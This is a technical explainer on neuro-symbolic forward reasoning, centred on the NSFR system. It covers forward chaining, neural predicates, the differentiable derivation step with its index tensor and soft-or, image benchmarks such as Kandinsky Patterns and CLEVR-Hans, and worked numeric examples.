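# Neuro-symbolic forward reasoning: differentiable derivation of facts from learned concepts and logic rules

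## Facts, rules and forward chaining

Neuro-symbolic forward reasoning is a family of machine-learning methods that combine a neural network with logical rules. The network turns an input, usually an image, into simple facts about the objects in it, each with a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The method then applies the rules step by step to derive further facts, until it reaches the one that answers the question. Each step is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the network, and sometimes the choice of rules, to reduce errors in the final answer. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) introduced the name in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning*, along with NSFR, a system that classifies images.

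Each image contains several objects, and a pattern among them determines the label, such as two objects of the same shape lying close together. A conventional classifier can learn to label such images from examples, but it outputs a score, from which a user cannot see which objects mattered or which of their properties did. The aim here is to produce both the label and the reason for it, for example that an image fits the pattern because obj1 and obj2 are both circles and are near each other.

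### Writing the pattern down

A predicate is a named property or relation, such as shape or closeby. Applied to particular things it gives a fact: shape(obj1, circle), say, or closeby(obj1, obj2). Logic papers call this a ground atom, and it may turn out true or false of a given image. Names in lower case stand for particular images, objects and attributes. A variable, in upper case, can stand for any of them. A rule has one conclusion, its head, and a list of conditions, its body. Two rules capture the pattern, in a vocabulary close to that of NSFR:

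```
kp(X) ← in(O1,X), in(O2,X), same_shape_pair(O1,O2), closeby(O1,O2)
same_shape_pair(O1,O2) ← shape(O1,Z), shape(O2,Z)
```

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". An image X fits the pattern kp (for "Kandinsky pattern", after a benchmark described below) if it contains two objects that form a same-shape pair and lie close together. Two objects form a same-shape pair if both have the same shape Z. A variable that appears only in the body, like Z, needs just one value that makes the body true.

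Replacing every variable by something particular gives a rule instance, and grounding means listing the instances that the reasoner will consider. For an image img with two objects and three possible shapes, four are enough:

```
kp(img) ← in(obj1,img), in(obj2,img), same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2), closeby(obj1,obj2)
same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) ← shape(obj1,square), shape(obj2,square)
same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) ← shape(obj1,circle), shape(obj2,circle)
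same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) ← shape(obj1,triangle), shape(obj2,triangle)
```

Both relations are symmetric, so the list needs each pair only once. It must leave out pairs of an object with itself. Otherwise every image would fit, since any object has the same shape as itself and is at zero distance from itself.

The list grows quickly with the number of objects. Four objects make six pairs and 24 instances, while nine make 36 pairs and 144 instances. A pattern that involves four objects at once makes the list much longer, because nine objects can fill four distinct places in 3,024 ways.

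### Running the rules to the end

Forward chaining applies the rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, define a single pass exactly. Let R be the set of rules, ground(R) the set of its rule instances, and F the set of facts that hold so far. Then

$$cn_R(F) = F \cup \{\, \gamma \mid (\gamma \leftarrow \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_m) \in \mathrm{ground}(R) \text{ and } \gamma_1, \dots, \gamma_m \in F \,\}$$

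Each pass keeps every fact in F and adds the head of each rule instance whose conditions are all already in F. A fact added in one pass cannot be used to derive others until the next pass.

Their example is a graph with three points and three one-way edges, from a to b, from b to c, and from c back to a. Two rules define when one point is connected to another:

```
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Y)
connected(X,Y) ← edge(X,Z), connected(Z,Y)
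```

The edges count as rules with no conditions, so the process can start from the empty set.

| Pass | Facts added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | edge(a,b), edge(b,c), edge(c,a) | 3 |
| 2 | connected(a,b), connected(b,c), connected(c,a) | 6 |
| 3 | connected(a,c), connected(b,a), connected(c,b) | 9 |
| 4 | connected(a,a), connected(b,b), connected(c,c) | 12 |
| 5 | none | 12 |

Pass 2 derives a connection from each edge. In pass 3, edge(a,b) and connected(b,c) give connected(a,c), a route of two edges. In pass 4, edge(a,b) and connected(b,a) give connected(a,a), a route from a back to itself. Pass 5 adds no facts, and because the same facts always yield the same result, no later pass will either.

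Forward chaining labels the image in two passes. The starting facts are in(obj1,img), in(obj2,img), shape(obj1,circle), shape(obj2,circle) and closeby(obj1,obj2). In the first pass, the circle instance adds same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2). In the second, the kp instance adds kp(img). Tracing kp(img) back through the two instances explains the label.

*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) traces the operator to van Emden and Kowalski's 1976 work. Its version returns only the heads and does not carry F over. In the graph example this makes no difference, because the edges are part of the program and are returned at every pass. It would matter in the image example, because the starting facts come from the network and closeby(obj1,obj2) would be gone by the time the kp rule needed it.

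### Why the process stops

Three points allow nine possible edge facts and nine possible connected facts, 18 in all. A pass never removes a fact, so at most 18 passes can add a new fact. The same argument applies to any program with a finite number of possible facts. Evans and Grefenstette also leave out negation, so a fact added later never invalidates an earlier conclusion.

Forward chaining may never finish if the rules contain function symbols, which build new names out of old ones without limit. For example, if s stands for "successor", 0 gives s(0), s(s(0)) and so on. Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples*, discuss a rule that a number is even if the number two below it is even. Starting from the fact that 0 is even, forward chaining derives that 2 is even, then 4, then 6, adding one new fact per pass forever.

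Lists and trees are hard to describe without such symbols, so some systems allow them and limit the number of facts in another way. In *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2023) limit how deeply the symbols can be nested. According to Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues, in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, most practical neuro-symbolic systems stay finite anyway because their function symbols apply only to a bounded set of inputs, such as a fixed collection of images.

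### Starting from the question instead

Forward chaining derives every fact that follows from the rules and known facts, whether or not it is needed. Backward chaining starts from a question and breaks it into smaller ones. For example, connected(a,c) cannot be proved with the rule that makes every edge a connection, because edge(a,c) is not among the facts. The recursive rule requires edge(a,Z) and connected(Z,c) for some Z. The fact edge(a,b) sets Z to b, which leaves connected(b,c), and this follows from edge(b,c) by the first rule. The search uses two edges and does not need to derive the other connections.

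But the search takes a different course for each question, and a naive version can loop forever on a graph with a cycle. For example, if we add a point d with no edges and ask for connected(a,d), the search moves on to connected(b,d), then connected(c,d), then connected(a,d) again. Forward chaining performs the same calculation for every image once the list of rule instances is fixed, so a computer can process many images together, as NSFR does.

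Forward and backward chaining also work well together. Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto work backward from the training examples to find which facts could matter, then chain forward over only those facts. If the question is whether 6 is even, two rounds backward collect the facts about 4 and 2 but not those about 3 and 5.

### Where true-or-false reasoning blocks learning

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. For each adjustable number in the network, the gradient shows how fast the error would change if that number changed slightly. Training moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the error through every operation and multiplying the derivatives along the way.

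Ordinary forward chaining prevents gradients from reaching the network that scores the facts. Suppose the network scores closeby(obj1,obj2) at 0.45, and the reasoner accepts only facts that score at least 0.5. The reasoner drops the fact and cannot derive kp(img), so the predicted label is wrong. Raising the score to 0.46 would not change the result, so the derivative is zero and training cannot correct the low score. At 0.5 the conclusion changes abruptly, so the derivative does not exist. *SoftReason* (AbdAlmageed, 2026) calls this the gradient gap and notes that the threshold also discards the network's uncertainty, since scores of 0.45 and 0.02 have the same effect.

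Choosing among candidate rules has the same problem if each rule is either on or off. Evans and Grefenstette instead gave the rules continuous weights, let facts take values between 0 and 1, and replaced "and" and "or" with smooth functions.

The gap matters only if the perception network is trained through the rules. In their 2021 experiments, Shindo and colleagues trained the network beforehand on annotated objects, supplied the correct rules, and left training it through the rules to future work. The experiments therefore test whether the combined system classifies well, but they are not evidence that learning through the rules works.

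### From pixels to objects

Rules apply to objects, but an image is a grid of pixels, so an object-centric perception network first converts the image into one vector per object. In NSFR's simplest illustration, the vector has eight entries: three for the probabilities of the colours red, yellow and blue, three for the probabilities of the shapes square, circle and triangle, and two for the object's position. If the network misses an object, that object gets no vector, and the rules cannot recover it.

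For flat figures, Shindo and colleagues used YOLO, an object detector that learns from annotated boxes. For three-dimensional scenes, they used slot attention, a method introduced by Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It starts from a handful of random vectors, called slots, and refines them over three rounds. In each round, every part of the image divides a fixed amount of attention among the slots. One slot can get more attention from a region only if the others get less, so the slots tend to represent different objects. Any slot can end up representing any object. The method separated the objects in simple rendered scenes almost perfectly after being trained only to reconstruct its input, without labels.

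Photographs are harder to work with. Recent slot methods for them all build on large pretrained vision models, according to *FORLA* (2025). *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which applies safety rules to a robot's camera images, also starts with a pretrained detector, Grounding DINO.

### Two benchmarks

Most of the image experiments use one of two collections of artificial scenes. Müller and Holzinger (2019), in *Kandinsky Patterns*, define a Kandinsky figure as a square image of one or more geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. The objects must be easy for a person to tell apart and may not overlap or cross the border. A statement is anything that is true or false of a figure, such as a mathematical function or an English sentence. A Kandinsky pattern is the set of all figures for which a given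 statement is true.

One of Müller and Holzinger's patterns requires two separate pairs of same-shaped objects, with matching colours in one pair and different colours in the other. The hypothesis "two pairs of objects with the same shape" is too general because it admits figures outside the pattern, while "two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour" is too narrow. Because the true statement is known, an experimenter can generate figures that expose either mistake. Müller and Holzinger built the collection mainly to test explanations, and only secondarily to test classification accuracy. Their definition is limited for testing explanations because it treats two statements as equivalent if they pick out the same figures, even when they express different reasons.

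CLEVR-Hans tests whether a model has learned the wrong feature. Its name joins CLEVR, an earlier set of rendered three-dimensional scenes, to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's movements. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a version with three classes:

| Class | Rule | Training and validation | Test |
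|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is always grey | its colour is random |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is always metal | it is metal or rubber |
| 3 | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | no misleading feature | no misleading feature |

A larger version has seven classes, four of them with misleading features, and some of its rules depend on position. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images. A model that relies on greyness will do well in validation and badly in the test, and the benchmark measures that drop. Heat maps, which highlight the pixels behind a prediction, are of little help here because they highlight the cube whether the model has used its shape or its colour. An explanation in terms of predicates can at least distinguish the two.

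### The line of systems

This line of work begins with ∂ILP (differentiable inductive logic programming), Evans and Grefenstette's system for learning rules from examples, whose journal version appeared in 2018. It used so much memory that it was restricted to predicates with at most two arguments. In 2021, Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto extended it to function symbols and longer rules, and NSFR applied the reasoning to images, using rules it was given. *αILP* (Shindo et al., 2023) then learned rules from visual scenes. NEUMANN (Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues, preprint 2023, journal version 2024) passes values along a graph, so its memory use grows with the sum of the number of facts and the number of rule instances, rather than with their product as in earlier systems. NeurRL learned rules from raw time series in 2025, and Gao and colleagues learned them in 2026 from images whose objects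 were not labeled. Other recent work focuses on the predicates. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) learns what "left of" should mean in each of three Atari games, with a system that descends from ∂ILP through the game-playing programs NLRL, NUDGE and BlendRL. Ye and colleagues keep human-written safety rules fixed and train the network that decides whether their conditions hold, and AbdAlmageed learns soft combinations of relations for answering questions about pictures.

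## Neural predicates: from network output to graded facts

The rules start from facts such as shape(obj1,circle) and closeby(obj1,obj2), but the perception network produces only a vector of numbers for each object. NSFR turns these vectors into facts with neural predicates. A neural predicate is a predicate together with a differentiable function, its valuation function. The function takes numbers that represent the predicate's arguments and returns the degree to which the fact holds, from 0 to 1. For a predicate p with n arguments, where a vector of length $d_i$ represents the i-th one, it has the form

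$$v_p : \mathbb{R}^{d_1} \times \dots \times \mathbb{R}^{d_n} \rightarrow [0,1]$$

The formula above is for a single image. Shindo and colleagues write the definition for a batch of images, so their function returns one value per image. Despite the name, a neural predicate's function need not be a neural network. The one for closeby has two adjustable numbers, though a larger network could replace it.

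Every argument also has a type, such as object, colour or shape. Since color takes an object and then a colour, color(obj1,red) is a possible fact but color(red,obj1) is not. The predicates same_shape_pair and kp are not neural. They have no valuation function and can get a value only from the rules.

### The fact converter

NSFR's fact converter fills in the starting values. It first represents every name numerically. An object name stands for one of the network's vectors, obj1 for the first and obj2 for the second. An attribute name stands for a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in that attribute's position and 0 everywhere else. If the colours are ordered red, yellow, blue, the code for red is (1, 0, 0).

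For flat figures, the detector's vector has 11 entries. Four give the corners of the box around the object, three the colours, three the shapes, and one the objectness, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object at all. Suppose the detector returns these numbers for the two circles in img, with positions as fractions of the image's width and height:

| Entries | obj1 | obj2 |
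|---|---|---|
| Top-left corner | (0.25, 0.35) | (0.37, 0.51) |
| Bottom-right corner | (0.35, 0.45) | (0.47, 0.61) |
| Red, yellow, blue | 0.90, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.85 |
| Square, circle, triangle | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Objectness | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The converter then goes through a fixed list of all possible facts and assigns each a number. If a fact's predicate is neural, the converter calls the valuation function to compute the number. Otherwise, the fact gets 1 if the user has listed it as background knowledge and 0 if not. These numbers form the valuation at step 0, along with two dummy entries, one always 1 and one always 0, that serve as padding in the derivation step.

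Background knowledge covers facts that hold in every image, such as diff_color(red,blue). The user has to list them all, because the converter treats any missing fact as false. The list that Shindo and colleagues print pairs red with blue and red with yellow, in both orders, but omits blue with yellow. With this list, a blue circle and a yellow circle would not count as differently coloured. NSFR still labelled every test figure correctly on two patterns that depend on this comparison, so the omission is probably an error in the paper rather than in the program.

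### Reading a value off and computing one

The value for a colour is already in the object's vector, so the function for color only has to pick it out. It multiplies the colour entries z by the one-hot code a and adds up the results:

$$v_{\text{color}}(z, a) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} z_k\, a_k$$

For color(obj1,red) this is 0.90 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0 = 0.90. The same calculation works for every object and colour, and gradients can pass through it. If the detector's score for red rises by 0.01, the value of color(obj1,red) also rises by 0.01. The function for shape does the same with the shape entries, and the function for the predicate in returns the objectness.

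No entry in the vector shows whether two objects are close together. The function for closeby has to compute this from the centres of the two boxes, $c_1$ and $c_2$:

$$v_{\text{closeby}} = \sigma\big(w\,\lVert c_1 - c_2 \rVert + b\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The distance goes through a linear function with a learned weight w and offset b, and the sigmoid σ then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose training has produced w = −20 and b = 6. The centres of the two circles, (0.30, 0.40) and (0.42, 0.56), are 0.20 apart. The linear function gives −20 × 0.20 + 6 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88. Two objects 0.30 apart would get 0.50, and two objects 0.50 apart would get 0.02. If obj2 moved 0.01 closer to obj1, the value would rise from 0.88 to 0.90.

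The image therefore enters the reasoner with these values, along with colour values that the rules for kp do not use:

| Fact | Origin of the value | Value at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| in(obj1,img) | objectness | 0.99 |
| in(obj2,img) | objectness | 0.98 |
| shape(obj1, square / circle / triangle) | shape entries | 0.05 / 0.90 / 0.05 |
| shape(obj2, square / circle / triangle) | shape entries | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 |
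| closeby(obj1,obj2) | sigmoid of distance | 0.88 |
| same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) | none yet | 0 |
| kp(img) | none yet | 0 |

The last two zeros mean only that no rule has produced these facts yet, whereas the 0.05 for shape(obj1,square) comes from the detector and counts as evidence against the fact.

NSFR's other predicates follow the same two patterns. In CLEVR-Hans scenes, size and material come directly from the network's output, as colour and shape do. The predicate online, which holds when five objects are in a row, has its own parameters. Its function fits a line through the five centres, measures the error of the fit, and passes the error through a linear function and a sigmoid. The function for leftside takes an object's horizontal position as input, and the function for front takes the coordinates of two objects.

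The functions for leftside, rightside and front also multiply their result by the objectness of each object involved, but the function for closeby does not. This keeps slots that contain no object from getting high scores. However, if a rule has both in(O1,X) and leftside(O1) among its conditions, the reasoner counts the objectness of O1 twice when it multiplies the conditions together, so an objectness of 0.9 multiplies the result by 0.81.

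### Three stages of training

Shindo and colleagues train the parts of NSFR one after another, starting with the detector, a small version of YOLO with 7.3 million parameters. They generate 15,000 training figures that follow no pattern, each with two to ten randomly placed objects, and label every object with a box and one of nine classes, such as "red circle" or "blue square".

Next, the researchers trained the predicates that have their own parameters, using 5,000 examples each for closeby and online. The examples can be labelled images, which the trained detector turns into vectors, or labelled numbers. For the three-dimensional scenes, they used 10,000 positive and negative examples for each of leftside, rightside and front.

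In the last stage NSFR applies the hand-written rules to figures that do contain patterns, while the detector and the predicates stay fixed.

This supervision is much richer than a label per image. The detector's training set contains between 30,000 and 150,000 annotated objects, whereas a typical Kandinsky pattern comes with 5,000 training figures and one yes-or-no label for each. The program that draws the artificial figures can generate the annotations automatically. For photographs, someone would have to draw the boxes by hand or use a detector trained on existing annotations. The three-dimensional scenes need no boxes, but they need a list of the objects in each training image with their shapes, sizes, colours, materials and positions.

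Each concept example takes less work to produce, and 5,000 are far more than one needs to fit two numbers. The main drawback is that someone must decide in advance which concepts the rules will need and supply labels for each, so adding a relation requires a new labelled set.

Shindo and colleagues give no separate accuracy for the predicates closeby and online, but one of their patterns provides some indirect evidence for closeby. The pattern requires only that two of a figure's four objects be close together, and NSFR classified all 2,000 test figures correctly. To reject a figure, it had to give low values to all six pairs. This shows that closeby matches the notion of closeness in those computer-generated figures, but it does not test closeness in photographs.

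### The same name in other systems

The term "neural predicate" has a different meaning in DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming system that Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. There, a neural network maps an input to a probability distribution over a set of outcomes. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, it returns ten probabilities that add up to 1, one for each of digit(img,0) to digit(img,9). A yes-or-no relation is the case with two outcomes.

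NSFR assigns each fact a value separately and does not record that some facts exclude others. The colour values of one object may add up to 1 because of how the detector works, but the reasoner does not use this. Suppose an object scores 0.5 for red and 0.5 for blue, and a rule requires it to be both. NSFR multiplies the values and gets 0.25, whereas DeepProbLog treats the two colours as alternative outcomes and gives a probability of 0.

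Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine and colleagues described in 2022, are closer to NSFR in form. They also represent objects as vectors and each predicate as a function that returns a truth value between 0 and 1. Badreddine and colleagues call this assignment "grounding", which here does not mean listing rule instances. The main difference from NSFR is what the rules do. In a Logic Tensor Network, same_shape_pair would have its own function, and its defining rule would act as a constraint during training, pushing that function towards agreement with shape. In NSFR, same_shape_pair has no function, and the reasoner derives its value by applying the rule.

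### Hard cases

Closeness is vague, and closeby can express this with intermediate values such as 0.50, but the slope of its curve depends on the training labels. If a program labels every pair under a distance of 0.30 as close and all others as not close, training keeps making w more negative, because a steeper curve always fits such labels better. With longer training, closeby therefore behaves more like the hard threshold it was meant to replace. If people supply the labels and disagree about borderline pairs, the curve stays gradual, and its height at a given distance roughly matches the share of people who would call that pair close, whether or not later reasoning uses it as a probability.

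The function also depends only on the distance between centres, so two large objects that nearly touch can get the same value as two small ones with a wide gap between them. The definition allows a better function, because the vectors include the box corners.

If the detector misses an object, its objectness is close to 0, and so is the value of `in` for that object. Because the rules contain no negation, a missing object can only lower the value of `kp(img)`. Patterns that involve every object are affected most. One of the Kandinsky patterns requires three red, three blue and three yellow objects, so missing a single object is enough to prevent the pattern from being recognized.

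Unused entries can cause the opposite error. NSFR reserves space for a maximum number of objects, and most images have fewer. If two unused vectors contain only zeros, their centres coincide, so closeby gives them σ(6), or 0.998. Without the conditions in(O1,X) and in(O2,X) in the kp rule, an empty image could appear to contain a close pair.

The last difficulty is handling attributes outside the vocabulary. If a green triangle appears among the Kandinsky figures, color(obj1,green) is not a possible fact, because green has no one-hot code. If the detector's colour scores must sum to 1, the triangle will look partly yellow and partly blue. Otherwise, all three scores may be low, and the triangle will seem to have no colour. Neither result marks the colour as new. To add green, the user has to extend the codes, annotate new figures, retrain the detector and list which colours differ from green.

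### Using vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture, can remove the need for the fixed vocabulary. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) let such a model choose the vocabulary for each task, so nobody has to annotate objects or train a detector. The model proposes relevant objects, properties and actions from a few example images. It then describes each image in these terms, for example as a birthday cake and colourful candles, and a search program looks for a rule that separates the positive examples from the negative ones.

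The descriptions are lists of words without degrees of truth, and they can be incomplete. On tasks from CLEVR-Hans, the models often left out an object's size even when "small" and "large" were in the vocabulary. Wüst and colleagues suggest this is because size is relative. When they added direct questions about whether an object is small or large compared with the others, accuracy with InternVL3-14B rose from 73% to 96%. The system also has no separate representation for each object, which limits its use for spatial relations like closeby. Wüst and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final rules and how often the descriptions had the right format, but not how often individual facts were correct.

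Other systems query a model about each fact separately. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), the prompt contains a predicate with descriptions of particular objects filled in, and the model outputs "true", "false" or "unknown". The system treats "unknown" as false, much as NSFR's converter assigns 0 to anything it has no value for.

Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, did measure the accuracy of individual facts. Their benchmark includes tasks in which a planning program has to move coloured blocks or direct a simulated household robot, and it relies on a vision-language model for the state of the world. A template turns each fact into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent is holding a bowl. In the block tasks, the stronger models were almost perfect on left of, right of and on. The household was much harder. GPT-5.2 answered correctly at these rates:

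| Predicate | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| ontop | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| inside | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| nextto | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| open | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| reachable | 49% | 42% | 63% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an open model, did better on nextto, with 72% to 81%. The comparison is loose because each model's earlier answers affected the planner's actions, which determined the questions it was asked next. Newer models may also do better.

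Some of the errors on nextto may occur because the model and the simulator define the relation differently. Merler and colleagues mention ambiguity that depends on the camera's viewpoint, and asking whether two objects are next to each other does not specify the simulator's criterion. NSFR avoids this problem by training closeby on labelled examples of the intended relation. A pretrained model doesn't need those examples, but it applies whatever meaning of the word it learned in pretraining.

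Small error rates also add up. A household task can require up to 120 answers, and one wrong answer can ruin the plan. If errors were independent, only about 30% of tasks with 120 answers would be free of mistakes at 99% accuracy, and 0.2% at 95% accuracy. The systems that used vision-language models in this way solved 46% of the block tasks but only 5% of the household tasks, where the robot also sees only part of its surroundings.

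A plain yes or no does not meet NSFR's definition of a neural predicate, because it has no degree and no derivative. *NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) comes closer to meeting it. It draws boxes around the objects in question, obtains a score for the concept from a vision-language model, and uses the scores to reason under uncertainty. A forward reasoner could take such scores as starting values without changing its rules. It could also learn rule weights from them while the vision-language model stays fixed, because the gradient for a rule weight need not pass through the network that produced the facts. However, querying a large model about every fact separately takes more computing time. For the closeby predicate alone, nine objects form 36 pairs and require 36 queries, whereas NSFR evaluates one short formula per pair.

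## The differentiable derivation step

The fact converter leaves kp(img) and same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) at 0 because only the rules can derive them. A derivation step applies all the rules once to the current valuation and returns the next one, much as a pass of forward chaining adds facts to a set. For each rule instance, the step multiplies the values of the conditions. If several instances have the same conclusion, it combines their products with a soft-or, a smooth approximation of the maximum. A second soft-or combines the result with the fact's previous value, so that earlier conclusions carry over.

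### The index tensor

A GPU is fast when it performs the same calculation on large arrays of numbers, so NSFR puts all the rule instances into one array before it processes any image. It numbers the possible facts and records, for each rule instance, the numbers of the facts that serve as its conditions. The array is called the index tensor and has four dimensions:

$$I \in \mathbb{N}^{C \times G \times S \times L}$$

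C is the number of rules, G is the number of possible facts, and L is the number of conditions in the longest rule. S is the largest number of variable assignments that any rule needs for one conclusion. An assignment gives an object or attribute to every variable that appears only in the rule's body. The entry $I_{i,j,k,l}$ is the index of the fact used as the l-th condition when rule i derives fact j under assignment k.

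Shindo and colleagues illustrate this with two objects and the rule kp(X) ← in(O1,X), shape(O1,square), which holds if the image contains a square:

| Number | Fact | O1 = obj1 | O1 = obj2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 1 | true | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| 2 | kp(img) | [3, 5] | [4, 6] |
| 3 | in(obj1,img) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 4 | in(obj2,img) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 5 | shape(obj1,square) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
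| 6 | shape(obj2,square) | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |

Deriving kp(img) requires facts 3 and 5 when O1 = obj1, and facts 4 and 6 when O1 = obj2. The rule can never derive in(obj1,img), so the row for that fact points to fact 0, which is always false and makes the product 0.

The two dummy facts also pad the tensor, which has a fixed shape even though rules differ in size. If a rule has fewer than L conditions, the remaining places point to true, since multiplying by 1 changes nothing. If it has fewer than S assignments, the spare ones must point to false, or they would count as successful derivations.

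NSFR leaves out any assignment that gives the same object to two variables. Shindo and colleagues do this to save memory, but it also keeps an object from forming a pair with itself. Ordinary logic lets two variables stand for the same thing, but in NSFR a rule that uses one variable for the first object's colour and another for the second's could never match two red objects.

### From one valuation to the next

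Let v be the current valuation of one image, and v[n] the value of fact number n. Rule i then gives fact j the value

$$c_i[j] = \operatorname{softor}^{\gamma}_{k} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} v\big[ I_{i,j,k,l} \big]$$

The inner part fetches the values of the conditions and multiplies them, once for each assignment k. The soft-or then combines the assignments, since one that works is enough. It is defined as

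$$\operatorname{softor}^{\gamma}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{x_m/\gamma}$$

The number γ controls the smoothing, and Shindo and colleagues set it to 0.01 in all their image experiments. At that setting, the soft-or of 0.72 and 0.02 is 0.72 to many decimal places. The soft-or of two equal inputs exceeds either one by γ log 2, or about 0.007. If any result exceeds 1, NSFR divides all the results by the largest.

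For a batch of images, the same index tensor serves every image, and the calculation for rule i becomes a chain of three array operations:

$$C_i = \operatorname{softor}^{\gamma}_{2}\big(\operatorname{prod}_{3}(\operatorname{gather}_{1}(V, I_i))\big)$$

The subscripts number the dimensions of the array, with 0 for images, 1 for facts, 2 for assignments and 3 for conditions. The equation in the NSFR paper swaps 2 and 3, which must be a slip. As printed, it would multiply across assignments and take the soft-or across conditions. The rule for squares would then accept any image that contains two objects, because in(obj1,img) times in(obj2,img) is close to 1 whatever their shapes. The paper also says that the soft-or ranges over assignments, which agrees with the order used here.

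The results of the different rules still have to be combined. NSFR does this with rule weights, which a later section covers. When the user supplies the correct program, the weights simply select each of its rules, and the step takes the soft-or of their results. Writing r(v) for this combined result, the next valuation is

$$v^{(t+1)} = \operatorname{softor}^{\gamma}\big(v^{(t)},\, r(v^{(t)})\big)$$

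The user chooses the number of steps T in advance. T must be at least the length of the longest chain of rules leading to the answer, which is two for the kp program.

### Two circles, worked through

The example uses the two circles again, with rounder numbers and only two possible shapes. Its rules are the same as before:

```
same_shape_pair(X,Y) ← shape(X,Z), shape(Y,Z)
kp(X) ← in(O1,X), in(O2,X), same_shape_pair(O1,O2), closeby(O1,O2)
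```

Without pairs of an object with itself, there are 13 facts:

| Number | Fact | Value at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | false, true | 0, 1 |
| 2 | kp(img) | 0 |
| 3, 4 | same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2), same_shape_pair(obj2,obj1) | 0, 0 |
| 5, 6 | in(obj1,img), in(obj2,img) | 1, 1 |
| 7, 8 | shape(obj1,circle), shape(obj1,square) | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 9, 10 | shape(obj2,circle), shape(obj2,square) | 0.8, 0.2 |
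| 11, 12 | closeby(obj1,obj2), closeby(obj2,obj1) | 0.9, 0.9 |

The hand-written list in the first section could name each pair once, because both relations are symmetric. NSFR makes no use of the symmetry and lists both orders, which gives six rule instances:

| Conclusion | Assignment | Condition numbers | Product in step 1 | Product in step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) | Z = circle | 7, 9, 1, 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
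| same_shape_pair(obj1,obj2) | Z = square | 8, 10, 1, 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| same_shape_pair(obj2,obj1) | Z = circle | 9, 7, 1, 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| same_shape_pair(obj2,obj1) | Z = square | 10, 8, 1, 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| kp(img) | O1 = obj1, O2 = obj2 | 5, 6, 3, 11 | 0 | 0.648 |
| kp(img) | O1 = obj2, O2 = obj1 | 6, 5, 4, 12 | 0 | 0.648 |

In step 1, the circle assignment gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the square assignment gives 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Their soft-or is 0.72, which stays the same when combined with the previous value of 0. Both products for kp(img) are 0 because same_shape_pair was 0 when the step began. The soft-or of several zeros is slightly above zero, so kp(img) ends the step at 0.016.

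In step 2, same_shape_pair has the value 0.72, so each assignment for kp(img) gives 1 × 1 × 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648. The soft-or of the two is

$$0.01 \times \log\big(e^{64.8} + e^{64.8}\big) = 0.648 + 0.01 \times \log 2 \approx 0.655$$

The previous value of 0.016 is too small to affect the result, so the image fits the pattern to degree 0.655. This includes an extra 0.007 from counting the same pair in both orders.

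A third step raises kp(img) to about 0.665, even though every fact has already been derived, because the rules derive the same conclusions again and the soft-or adds a little each time. The value therefore depends slightly on the number of steps, whereas ordinary forward chaining would add nothing in a third pass.

The example follows the formal definition of the index tensor, in which the row for true points to false because no rule has true as its head. In the small table above, however, that row is [1, 1]. The soft-or of two ones is 1.007, so with that row NSFR would divide every value by 1.007 three times per step, and the final value for kp(img) would be about 0.62.

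### What training can and cannot change

NSFR builds the index tensor by matching rule heads to facts and substituting names for variables. These operations are discrete and have no derivatives, but none are needed because the tensor depends only on the rules and the list of possible facts, and contains no adjustable numbers. It is the same for every image, so NSFR builds it once.

Everything after that is differentiable. Looking up a fact's value copies it, so the derivative is 1. Products, sums, exponentials and logarithms have ordinary derivatives. Gradients can therefore flow from kp(img) back to the starting facts, and from there into the neural predicates and the perception network. The derivatives also indicate how much each fact contributed, so they are useful for explanations.

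In the example, raising both closeby values from 0.90 to 0.91 raises kp(img) by 0.0072. Raising closeby also increases kp(img) when closeby is low. A change from 0.45 to 0.46, which made no difference under the hard threshold in the first section, raises kp(img) from 0.331 to 0.338.

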